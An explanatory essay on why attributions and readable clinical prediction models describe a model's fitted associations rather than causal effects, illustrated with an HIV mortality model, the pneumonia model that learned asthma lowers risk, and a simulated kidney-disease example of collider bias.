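# Why explanations of clinical prediction models do not establish causation, and what they are good for

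## Predictions, explanations and causes

A clinical prediction model is a rule that uses a patient's recorded details to estimate their risk of having a disease now, or of dying, relapsing or returning to hospital later. European cardiologists, for example, use SCORE2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from their age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Developers fit such rules to the records of past patients. With machine learning, they can fit rules too complex for anyone to read, with hundreds of branching trees or millions of network weights. Explainable AI methods were developed to show which details moved a given estimate. These methods describe the fitted rule, but their output looks very much like an explanation of what makes people ill and what would make them better, which doctors, patients and researchers often want to know.

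### One patient, two questions

*Mortality Prediction Among People Living With HIV on Antiretroviral Therapy* (Gedefaw, Biwota and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fitted to the electronic records of 12,871 people in Gondar, northwest Ethiopia, who were taking drugs that suppress HIV. The model uses the information on file when treatment began to estimate each patient's risk of death. It ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.859. AUROC is the chance that a random patient who died gets a higher estimate than a random patient who lived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

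For one of these patients, aged 45, the model's output was −0.653, compared with an average of −1.886. Both numbers are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), a scale on which many models add up their terms. They correspond to probabilities of about 34% and 13%. (The 13% is lower than the 20% of patients who died because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities.) The explanation divides the gap of 1.233 among the patient's features. Having no formal education added 0.84, a count of 140 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre added 0.54, and being married added 0.30. Living in a city subtracted 0.35, being well enough to work 0.12, and age 0.02. The other features account for the remaining few hundredths.

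This list is a reasonable explanation of why the model gave this patient 34%, but it doesn't show what would change the patient's chances. Marriage raised the estimate, but no doctor would recommend divorce to lower the risk. Changing "no formal education" to "secondary school" in the record would lower the estimate without helping the patient. Moving to the city might help if city patients died less often because clinics were near, but not if the reason was that they had more money or had been diagnosed sooner, since a move would bring neither. Gedefaw and colleagues nonetheless write that urban residence and working status "showed protective effects", and they hoped that the analysis would identify "clinically actionable risk factors". Both phrases are about what would change a patient's chances, but the evidence is about why the model gives its estimates.

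### How fitting works

The reason lies in what developers ask of a model when they fit it. Write *x* for a patient's features (the recorded inputs, such as age or a blood test), *y* for the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival, and *f*(*x*) for the estimated risk. The developer chooses a penalty for error. A common one is −ln *f*(*x*) if the patient died and −ln(1−*f*(*x*)) if the patient lived, so that an estimate of 90% for someone who died costs about 0.1 and an estimate of 1% costs 4.6. A computer then searches for the rule with the lowest average penalty over the *n* past cases:

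minimise (1/*n*) Σ penalty(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*))

Gradient boosting, the method behind the Gondar model, carries out the search by growing small decision trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough rule, the search ends at P(*Y*=1 | *X*=*x*), the proportion of patients with exactly those features who die. The procedure does not model how the features came to have their values. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that developers can reach this goal without any causal knowledge.

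Treatments show most plainly that a feature can predict death without causing it. Gu and Lu (2025), in *Machine learning-based predictive tools and nomogram for in-hospital mortality*, modelled deaths among 5,718 cancer patients in American intensive care units. Of the 844 patients who received a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, in the first day, 253 (30%) died in hospital. Of the 4,874 who did not, 586 (12%) died. Knowing whether a patient received the drug therefore improves prediction, and Gu and Lu's feature selection kept it among the final twelve features. But doctors give vasopressors to patients who are already in grave danger. Withholding the drug would not lower these patients' risk to 12%, and would probably kill some of them. Treatments are common features in intensive care models. The two most influential features in *Personalized sepsis mortality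 prediction* are mechanical ventilation and vasopressors.

Fitting for prediction can even favour a rule that its developers know to be false. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows this from a standard breakdown of the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected error = Var(*Y*) + bias² + Var(*f̂*)

A prediction model's expected error has three parts: scatter in outcomes that no model can remove, bias from using the wrong form of model, and variance from estimating the model on one limited sample. A scientist who wants the true form tries to remove the bias, whereas a forecaster tries to minimize the total error. With few patients, the forecaster may do better to leave out a real but weak cause, because estimating its effect adds more variance than omitting it adds bias. The absence of a feature from a good prediction model is therefore poor evidence that the feature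 is harmless.

### Attributions and readable models

The numbers in the Gondar list are attributions. An attribution measures how much one feature moved a prediction away from a reference value, usually the average prediction. In a simple example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. The five-point difference divides into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. SHAP values, the most widely used attributions, divide the difference using a formula from game theory.

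SHAP gives post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a fitted model produced by a separate method that feeds the model altered inputs or inspects its parts. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read its workings directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score that a nurse can add up. Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the reader, and Carriero and colleagues point out that a decision tree or a regression with hundreds of interacting features can be too complex for anyone to follow.

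Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the patterns in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation describes the model. An interpretable model largely removes errors of description because people can read the model itself, but it doesn't show what causes the outcome. If Gu and Lu had published only a points score, every doctor could have read correctly how many points a vasopressor adds, but those points would still have reflected who gets the drug. Epidemiologists have long warned against reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect, because the assumptions this requires usually hold for one variable at most.

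### Causes and causal graphs

A causal effect is the change in an outcome that would follow from changing one thing by intervention. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the effect of a treatment *X* on death *Y* is

P(*Y*=1 | do(*X*=1)) − P(*Y*=1 | do(*X*=0))

where "do" means that someone sets *X* for every patient, whatever their condition. Take away the two "do"s and the result is the plain difference between patients who happened to get the treatment and patients who did not. For vasopressors in Gu and Lu's data that difference is 18 percentage points, and anyone can compute it from the records. The causal effect is a different quantity, possibly with the opposite sign, and it takes an experiment or some outside assumptions to get at it.

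Researchers draw such assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to the variables they directly affect. The graph for the vasopressor case has three arrows: shock → drug, shock → death, and drug → death. Shock is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome, which makes them vary together. If the records lack a good measure of shock, the model uses the drug as a proxy for it.

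A *mediator* lies on the path between a cause and the outcome. Starting HIV treatment late lets the CD4 count fall, and the low count leaves the patient vulnerable to fatal infections. If a model already includes the count, adding the delay improves its predictions only slightly, so the delay may receive a tiny attribution even though it caused the low count.

A *collider* has arrows pointing into it from two or more causes. Diabetes can produce a high blood sugar reading, and so can a recent meal. Among people with high readings, those who have just eaten are less likely to have diabetes, since the meal already accounts for the reading. A model with both features will correctly lower its estimate for people who have eaten, and the attribution will look as if eating protected them from diabetes. The same thing happens when researchers select their cases on a collider. Gedefaw and colleagues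 included only people with at least six months on treatment, which leaves out anyone who died sooner. Surviving those months depends on the state of the immune system and on many other things, such as money and family support, so these factors may be associated among the survivors in ways they are not among everyone who starts treatment.

### Changing the input and changing the patient

The claim that changing an input changes the model's output is a causal claim about the model. It is easy to test by altering the input, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. Whether changing what the input measures would change the patient's outcome is a separate causal question, about the world. Rerunning the model cannot answer it, because a rerun changes the recorded value without changing anything about the patient.

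An attribution does not necessarily show even how the model's prediction would change if a feature changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Suppose that the trees in the Gondar model split patients only at a CD4 count of 200. Raising this patient's count from 140 to 180 would then leave the estimate unchanged, despite the attribution of +0.54. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives examples in which a plot of SHAP values against age looks orderly but misrepresents what the model does when only age varies. The plot and the model's behavior agree in models that add up a separate term for each feature. For other models, the way to find out what changing an input does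 is to change it and check the new prediction.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for the same care from people who study the inner workings of language models. They use Pearl's three-step ladder: whether A varies with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence for a lower step does not establish a claim on a higher one. Rerunning a prediction model with changed inputs provides second-step evidence about the model, but the evidence about the patients in its records remains on the first step.

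Dropping a single word can turn a claim about a model's prediction into a claim about a patient's risk. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues heart disease models together with their explanations. In the description of the method, lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL reduces *predicted* risk, which rerunning the model can confirm. The example of what ten clinicians were shown omits "predicted": "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." The clinicians rated statements of this sort at 4.2 out of 5, and the feedback included the remark "I can tell the patient what to change". The advice to lower cholesterol is sound, but the evidence for it comes from randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which have found fewer heart attacks. The 15% comes from the model, and the same template would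 produce an equally fluent sentence about being married, whether or not marriage affects risk.

It is hard to say how often authors make this mistake, but *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a review of exploratory uses in medicine, describes it as frequent and sometimes unwitting. By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, explicitly warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing it would affect the chance of a birth.

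### Describing, predicting and explaining

Part of the trouble is that statisticians used the word "explanation" in a stricter sense well before explainable AI. Shmueli divides modelling by purpose into describing, which summarises the structure of the data compactly, predicting, which estimates the outcomes of new or future cases, and explaining, which tests a causal account. Carriero and colleagues apply this division to medicine. A list of traits that are more common in women with breast cancer is a description, a ten-year heart risk from SCORE2 is a prediction, and an answer to "what if this patient stops smoking?" is an explanation. They argue that SHAP output is a description of a model and, through the model, of the data to which developers fitted it.

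The mathematics of a model does not show whether it is predictive or causal. Shmueli notes that social scientists usually test causal theories by fitting ordinary regressions to observational data, as a forecaster might, and that the justification for interpreting the results causally comes from the theory. That theory may be wrong, but it is stated openly and others can challenge it, whereas a clinical prediction model generally has no causal theory behind it.

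She also distinguishes a theoretical construct from the variable recorded to measure it. Only the recorded variable matters for prediction, but explanation requires deciding what that variable stands for. This is difficult for the Gondar model's leading feature, "no formal education". It might matter because schooling helps people follow a course of treatment, or it might be a sign of poverty. Gedefaw and colleagues speak of socioeconomic vulnerability. The 34% estimate is equally good either way, but a health ministry choosing between literacy classes and food support would need to know which explanation was right.

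### Discovery, debugging and justification

Explanations are still useful, but their value depends on the job. The usual list of jobs goes back to Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018). *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) summarises the survey's four motives for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, control a system, improve a model, and discover something new. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Goals of Interpretability* of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, includes control in improvement, which leaves three. These can be called discovery, debugging and justification, though Molnar's "improvement" is a little wider than debugging. For example, in a contest to forecast water supply, he found that mountain snow was the most important feature, looked for better snow data,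 and got a better model.

Debugging is the least demanding use of an explanation, because the claim is only about the model and developers can check it by rerunning the model. Molnar suggests that if a feature pushes the estimate in an absurd direction, the developer may have swapped the outcome labels, and if a feature known to be important has no influence, there may be an error in the data processing. It takes more knowledge to identify a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts well in the development data for reasons that will not hold where the model is used. The best-known medical example is a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. An explanation can reveal such a pattern, but someone has to know how the hospital treated those patients to judge it a fault.

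Scientific discovery requires claims about the world, not just about a model. Molnar's example is a study that used random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict almond yields, and then extracted the relation between fertiliser and predicted yield. A grower wants to know what adding fertiliser would do, which is a causal question. Murdoch and colleagues describe a defensible approach in which researchers treat the relations found in the model as suggestions, examine the promising ones with the methods of causal inference, and confirm them by experiment. Shmueli also counts new hypotheses among the scientific benefits of prediction, because large data sets contain patterns that nobody would have thought to propose. *cc-Shapley* (2026), however, calls it an illusion to expect attributions to reveal such patterns unless researchers add causal knowledge. Its main example is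 a collider with the same structure as the blood sugar case. This objection rules out reading the sign or size of an attribution as a finding. It is weaker against using attributions to choose what to test, although testing a list full of colliders would waste a lot of laboratory time, and removing them takes some causal knowledge.

The kind of claim needed to justify a prediction depends on who is asking. Molnar's interested parties include the people who act on a prediction, the people it affects, and auditors. A regulator who asks whether a device works as its maker describes needs a true account of the model and evidence of its accuracy. Someone refused a bank loan wants grounds to contest the refusal, or to learn what would reverse it. A claim about the model provides much of what they need too, because they want to change the bank's decision, and that decision follows the model's output.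 In medicine, the outcome a patient wants to change does not follow the model's output. The patient in Gondar could lower the estimate from 34% to 13% and gain nothing, unless the same change also altered the course of the infection.

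## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and people with mild infections were usually more comfortable at home. The group planned to estimate each patient's risk of death from what an emergency doctor already knows, admit the patients at high risk, and send the others home with antibiotics. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that uses only a few findings and that a doctor could work through on paper. Wrongly sending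 a patient home was worse than wrongly admitting one, so the doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die.

The team tried logistic regression (a weighted sum of features on the log-odds scale), neural networks, a program that learned if-then rules, and several other methods. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gave an AUROC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one data set. These figures match the 0.863 and 0.774 that Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 for 686 test patients, where the outcome included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage, because logistic regression scored 0.829 when the team fitted it to 800 patients but only 0.774 with 1,601. That drop might have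 come from how the team selected features. On a larger set of 14,199 patients, the network's AUROC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

The rule learner scored 0.851 on the 686 patients, close to the network's score, and people could read its rules. One rule labelled patients low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. On one of the data sets, it also produced the unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

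Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and that care explained it. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients. If hospitals used this pattern to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had produced it.

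The team could delete the rule from the rule-based model. Logistic regression had learned the same thing, and they could correct it by changing one weight. The neural network had presumably learned it too, and the team knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they set the network aside because they did not know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. For the planned clinical trial, the team chose logistic regression, which was less accurate than the network but readable.

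This reasoning is sound, though the network was not completely opaque, because anyone could have rerun it with one feature changed at a time. Combinations of features are harder to check, since 46 features make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three.

### How care can reverse an association

The doctors' account has a simple causal graph: asthma → care, care → death, and asthma → death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also brings faster and more intensive care, and the care prevents more deaths than the asthma causes. The features describe patients as they were around the time of admission. They include asthma but not the care that followed, so a well-fitted model estimates

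P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care = *c*) × P(care = *c* | asthma)

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. The first factor is the danger to an asthma patient who receives a given kind of care, and the second is the hospital's habit in handing it out. The model learns only the total.

Invented figures for 10,000 patients show how the habit can reverse the association. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose patients in each column are equally ill whichever care they get.

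| Invented data | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 54 of 900 (6%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Ordinary care | 20 of 100 (20%) | 972 of 8,100 (12%) |
| All patients | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) | 1,008 of 9,000 (11.2%) |

Asthma patients die more often than other patients who get the same kind of care, whether intensive or ordinary. They die less often overall because nine in ten of them get intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others. A model with asthma as its only feature would accurately estimate the risk of death as 7.4% for asthma patients and 11.2% for the others. Asthma would lower the log-odds of death by 0.46 overall but raise them by 0.61 among patients who got ordinary care. If the hospital relied on the model and gave all the asthma patients ordinary care, about 200 of them would die instead of 74.

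People often call this confounding by treatment, because an unrecorded treatment distorts the comparison between patients. In the graph, care is strictly a mediator, since asthma is what brings it about. Asthma even has a protective effect overall in the invented hospital, for as long as the staff keep favouring asthma patients. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to compare two other quantities:

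P(death | do(home), features) and P(death | do(hospital), features)

The project's larger data set could not supply the first of these, because all 14,199 patients, from 78 American hospitals, were inpatients (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). To use the models for admission decisions, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, as Ambrosino and colleagues had done. According to the doctors, it fails for asthma patients.

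The smaller data set did include people treated at home, but the problem remained. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom only five had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed they would have done equally well. Based on this and other assumptions, they estimated that following the network's recommendations could save the United States about $1.48 billion a year.

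### The additive model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with a newer kind of model. Each patient had 46 features, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-ray findings, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) had died. The model is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *g* converts the probability of death to log-odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *fⱼ* is a curve giving the score for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a surface giving the extra score for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The fitting procedure first builds the single-feature curves from many small decision trees, then searches for pairs that would reduce the remaining errors. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate model on patients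 left out of its fitting, selected ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

A reader can therefore inspect the whole model as 46 graphs and ten heat maps. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so positive scores raise the estimated risk and negative scores lower it. Each additional point multiplies the estimated odds of death by about 2.7.

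On 4,352 test patients, this model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but on these data a readable model could match boosted trees and random forests, which are too complex to read. Some of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves, because the logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had drawn up by hand, such as ages 69 to 72. When the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

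The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk score for patients who had it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the estimated risk, two effects the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended investigating further, and removing or editing the terms if the suspicion proved correct.

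The chest pain term shows how much such a guess depends on knowing what a feature records. The 2015 paper lists it as "history of chest pain", which suggests someone with a heart complaint who already sees a doctor regularly. The 1997 paper, describing the same database, lists pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when inhaling that the pneumonia itself can cause. Such pain might send people to hospital sooner, or it might be more common in a less deadly form of the infection, but the graph can't distinguish between any of these explanations.

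The graphs were useful for debugging. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that includes almost every healthy adult. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The curve described the model accurately, but it was flat there because of how the records were kept.

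In a section called "Correlation Does Not Imply Causation", Caruana and colleagues warn that the model's readability makes it tempting to read causation into its graphs. They write that the graphs explain the predictions accurately but still reflect correlations, and that adding or removing features and refitting would change the remaining curves. They could not tell whether details such as a jump in risk soon after 65 came from chance, other features, something unmeasured or a real change in patients' lives. They say the same about their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, it gave high scores to large doses of several cancer drugs. The model had learned that such doses are associated with readmission, but human experts had to infer that the cancer might not be responding to treatment.

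### What editing the model repairs

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert repair the model by either deleting the asthma term, which sets its score to zero for everyone, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term doesn't change the average score, because every term averages zero.

In the invented hospital, deleting the term would give an asthma patient an estimate of about 11%, roughly the average for all patients. This is better than 7.4% but still far below the 20% who die under ordinary care. Redrawing the term could bring the estimate up to 20%, if the expert knew how far to raise it. The expert could work this out from the 100 asthma patients in the invented table who got ordinary care. The real records contained no patients treated at home, so the expert would have to rely on other studies or their own judgement to set the height of the redrawn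 term.

For years, doctors have used the Pneumonia Severity Index, which gives no points for asthma. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived this score from the same 14,199 inpatients in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends home treatment for scores up to 90 and admission above that. It adds that many clinicians admit anyone with low blood oxygen, whatever the score. Those clinicians would admit some of the asthma patients whose risk the index underestimates, without having to assign points for asthma.

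Deleting a term is less reliable when features are correlated. Suppose most patients with asthma also wheeze. One model might give asthma −0.46 and wheezing 0, while another gives asthma −0.26 and wheezing −0.20. The two models give the same predictions for patients who have both, and they may be equally accurate. For these patients, deleting the asthma term removes the whole reduction from the first model but leaves −0.20 in the second. An expert looking only at the second model's asthma graph would not see the reduction that remains.

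Removing asthma from the data before fitting can be worse, because the model could still make the same predictions as before but with no asthma graph to inspect. One of the 46 features counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, the patient has. Subtracting the other nine yes-or-no entries from this count recovers the asthma entry. An additive model can do the equivalent by lowering the score for each disease in the count and raising the scores of the other nine diseases to compensate.

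The 2015 paper mentions removing the asthma feature as one way to repair a neural network, but Caruana's 2017 account says that removing such variables cannot solve the problem. His later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, recommend keeping suspect features during fitting, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and then editing the terms. With asthma in the data, the model is less likely to express the pattern through other features, so more of it appears where an expert can find it. This is good advice for making a model safer, but it does not guarantee that all of the pattern ends up in one graph.

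Editing the model does not make it causal either. The doctors noticed the asthma term because its sign was wrong, but treatment can also shrink a harmful effect without reversing it. In the 2015 model, very low diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) raises the score by as much as a full point. Doctors would expect an increase, but hospitals treat patients with very low blood pressure, so the term reflects their risk after treatment. Their risk would presumably be higher still at home. One of Caruana's slides is titled "Treatment Effects Ubiquitous in All Medical Data". If that is right, most of the terms that experts would leave unedited have the same defect as the asthma term, to a lesser degree.

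Deciding whether to admit a patient requires evidence about how similar patients fare at home and in hospital. The 1997 paper ruled out randomly assigning patients to one or the other as unethical, because some severely ill people would end up at home. It suggested instead randomising which doctors received the model's advice, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. Such a trial tests the effect of using a model, so it can show that the advice is safe on average even if no term in the model is a causal effect. However, a small group such as asthma patients could do badly without changing the average much.

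### How good is the evidence for the intensive care account?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues stated as fact that patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care, and that this lowered their risk below that of other patients. In Caruana's more cautious 2017 account, the doctors say that most of these patients were "probably" admitted at once, "or possibly even to the ICU". Both accounts are based on what the doctors said at a meeting.

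The project's earlier papers do not establish which data produced the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues, whom the 2015 paper cites for the rule learner, do not report the rule. The 1997 paper mentions asthma only in its lists of features. It gives the sizes of its rule sets, which ran from 90 to 427 rules, but does not print them. Asthma is not among the 22 variables in the 2005 paper's final 35 rules or the 102 in its logistic regression. The 14,199 inpatients are therefore the more likely source of the rule. Their records, as the 1997 paper describes them, had no feature for intensive care. The 2005 data did record intensive care, but counted an admission for respiratory failure as a bad outcome, so sending asthma patients to intensive care for that reason would have made asthma look more dangerous.

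The lower death rate among asthma patients could also come from how doctors chose whom to admit, even if every patient received identical treatment. All 14,199 patients had been admitted, so admission by itself cannot explain the difference. But doctors, knowing asthma to be a risk, may have admitted people who had it with milder pneumonia than they would accept in others. The asthma patients in the records would then be less ill on average and would die less often. Admission would be a collider, since both asthma and the severity of the pneumonia influence it. The blood tests and other findings among the features would correct for some of the difference in severity, but probably not all of it.

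Later studies raise the possibility that biology or asthma medicines play a part. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) reports a study by Joe Zein and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic of people in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Those with asthma had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital, after statistical adjustment. The clinic's own account, Consult QD's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, says the researchers excluded current and former smokers to reduce confusion with lung disease from smoking. Paying close attention to breathing would less obviously help someone with a urinary infection than someone with pneumonia. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) reports 35% lower odds of death for COVID-19 patients with asthma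 than for those with no airway disease. Patients with higher counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell often raised in asthma, also had lower odds of dying. But these studies followed people already in hospital, so earlier care and easier admission could also explain their results.

If intensive care saved the asthma patients, sending such patients home from the emergency department would be dangerous. If asthma or its treatment protects against severe infection, some of them might be as safe at home as the unedited model implies, and editing the model's asthma term would lead to unnecessary admissions. The additive model fits the records equally well under either explanation. Until there is better evidence, editing the term is the sensible precaution, because an unnecessary admission usually does less harm than a death at home.

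### Correct for an insurer, dangerous for an admission decision

Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that models trained on these data "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk. But two years later Caruana said that the pattern is neither right nor wrong in itself, and that whether the model is correct depends on how people will use it. His later slides describe the original model as correct for actuarial use, meaning an insurer's forecasts, but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

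An insurer setting money aside for next year's pneumonia patients wants to know how many will die under the care that hospitals already give. The fitting procedure estimates this risk, P(death | features). In the invented hospital, the insurer should expect 74 deaths among 1,000 asthma patients, and an edited model that predicted 200 would lead it to set aside the wrong amount. Regulators may demand more than accuracy from an insurer's model, but the unedited asthma term makes the forecast more accurate.

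Unlike the insurer, a hospital that uses the estimates to choose who gets care changes the care that produced them. A test on past patients will not reveal this problem, because those patients received the old care, and the unedited model will usually score higher on that test than the edited one. Even the insurer's forecast holds only while hospitals keep treating asthma patients as before. If the doctors' account is right and hospitals began sending these patients home because of the model's estimates, more of them would die than the insurer had forecast.

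## A simulated kidney disease model whose true causes are known

The pneumonia records fit several accounts of why asthma patients died less often, and nobody can look behind the records to see which is true. A simulation removes this obstacle. Researchers write down the causes themselves, generate patients from them, fit a model to the resulting records, and then compare the model's explanation with the causes. Carriero and colleagues did this for an imaginary hospital that wants to diagnose kidney disease. Their causal graph has three parts:

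- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, and age → hospital admission ← kidney disease
- insulin ← diabetes → kidney disease

Each arrow means that one variable increases another. Hypertension (high blood pressure), age and diabetes directly cause kidney disease, smoking causes it through hypertension, and insulin has no effect on kidney disease. The prediction model uses four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin. The records omit diabetes and include only hospital patients.

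Carriero and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 20,000 simulated patients and tested them on another 100,000. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, which means that about 30% of patients with an estimated risk of 30%, for example, had the disease. The test patients were simulated with the same causes and the same hospital as the first group, so these results show that the fitting worked, but not whether the model would work elsewhere.

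Carriero and colleagues then computed SHAP values for all 20,000 patients. Insulin influenced the estimates most and smoking least, and higher age lowered the estimates. Anyone who interpreted these results causally would conclude that insulin is dangerous, smoking is almost harmless and ageing protects the kidneys.

### Smoking ranks last

In the simulation, smoking affects kidney disease only by causing hypertension. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of 1,000 smokers have hypertension, compared with a fifth of 1,000 non-smokers. Suppose also that kidney disease affects 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. The smokers then have 125 cases (100 + 25) and the non-smokers 80 (40 + 40). If the smokers had never smoked, 45 of them would not have developed the disease.

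A model that already includes hypertension has no use for smoking, because among people with the same blood pressure smokers and non-smokers have the same risk:

P(disease | smoking, hypertension) = P(disease | hypertension)

The low rank therefore means only that smoking adds little to the prediction once the hospital has measured blood pressure. If the hospital stopped measuring blood pressure, smoking would become a useful feature, although its effect on the kidneys would not change. In practice, smoking would probably keep some weight even with blood pressure in the model, because it also harms the kidneys in other ways and a yes-or-no entry for hypertension records blood pressure only crudely.

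The hospital could remove the smoking question from this model with almost no loss of accuracy, but a health department would be making a serious mistake if it ended its anti-smoking campaign on that evidence.

### Age appears to protect the kidneys

Hospital admission is a collider in the graph, since both age and kidney disease lead to it. Older people enter hospital for many reasons, such as falls, strokes and heart trouble. Younger people have fewer reasons to be there, so kidney disease accounts for a larger share of those who are. The figures in this table are also invented:

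| Invented data | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with kidney disease | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |
| Admissions among people with the disease | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Admissions among people without it | 380 of 9,500 (4%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) |
| Hospital patients with kidney disease | 200 of 580 (34%) | 600 of 2,400 (25%) |

Kidney disease is twice as common in the older group, yet among hospital patients it is more common in the younger one. The reversal follows from how selection changes the odds:

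odds in hospital = odds in the population × P(admission | disease) / P(admission | no disease)

For the younger group the last fraction is 40/4, or 10, which raises the odds from 0.05 to 0.53. For the older group it is 60/20, or 3, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.33. Selection does not always reverse an association. If the fraction were the same in both groups, the odds ratio would not change. If the gap between the fractions were smaller, age would still look harmful, but less so. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns that studies of hospital patients can create, weaken, inflate or reverse an association. Epidemiologists have known about the hospital version, called Berkson's bias, for decades.

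Among people already in this hospital, the older ones are less likely to have kidney disease, but this does not mean that ageing lowers the risk. The association is useful for prediction there, and Carriero and colleagues suggest that developers might well keep age in a model meant for similar hospitals. A family doctor should not use such a model, because its estimates would be wrong for the wider population. With age as the only feature, a model fitted to the invented hospital would put a younger person's risk at 34% and an older person's at 25%, when the risks in the population are 5% and 10%. More data from the same hospital would not help, and the developers cannot examine the effect of admission because every patient in their data has been admitted.

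A collider can also distort a model of the general population if it is one of the model's features, as blood sugar was in the earlier example of diabetes and a recent meal. A simulation in *cc-Shapley* replaces the meal with body mass index (BMI). A high BMI is associated with more diabetes on its own, but its Shapley values are negative in a model that also includes current and average blood sugar.

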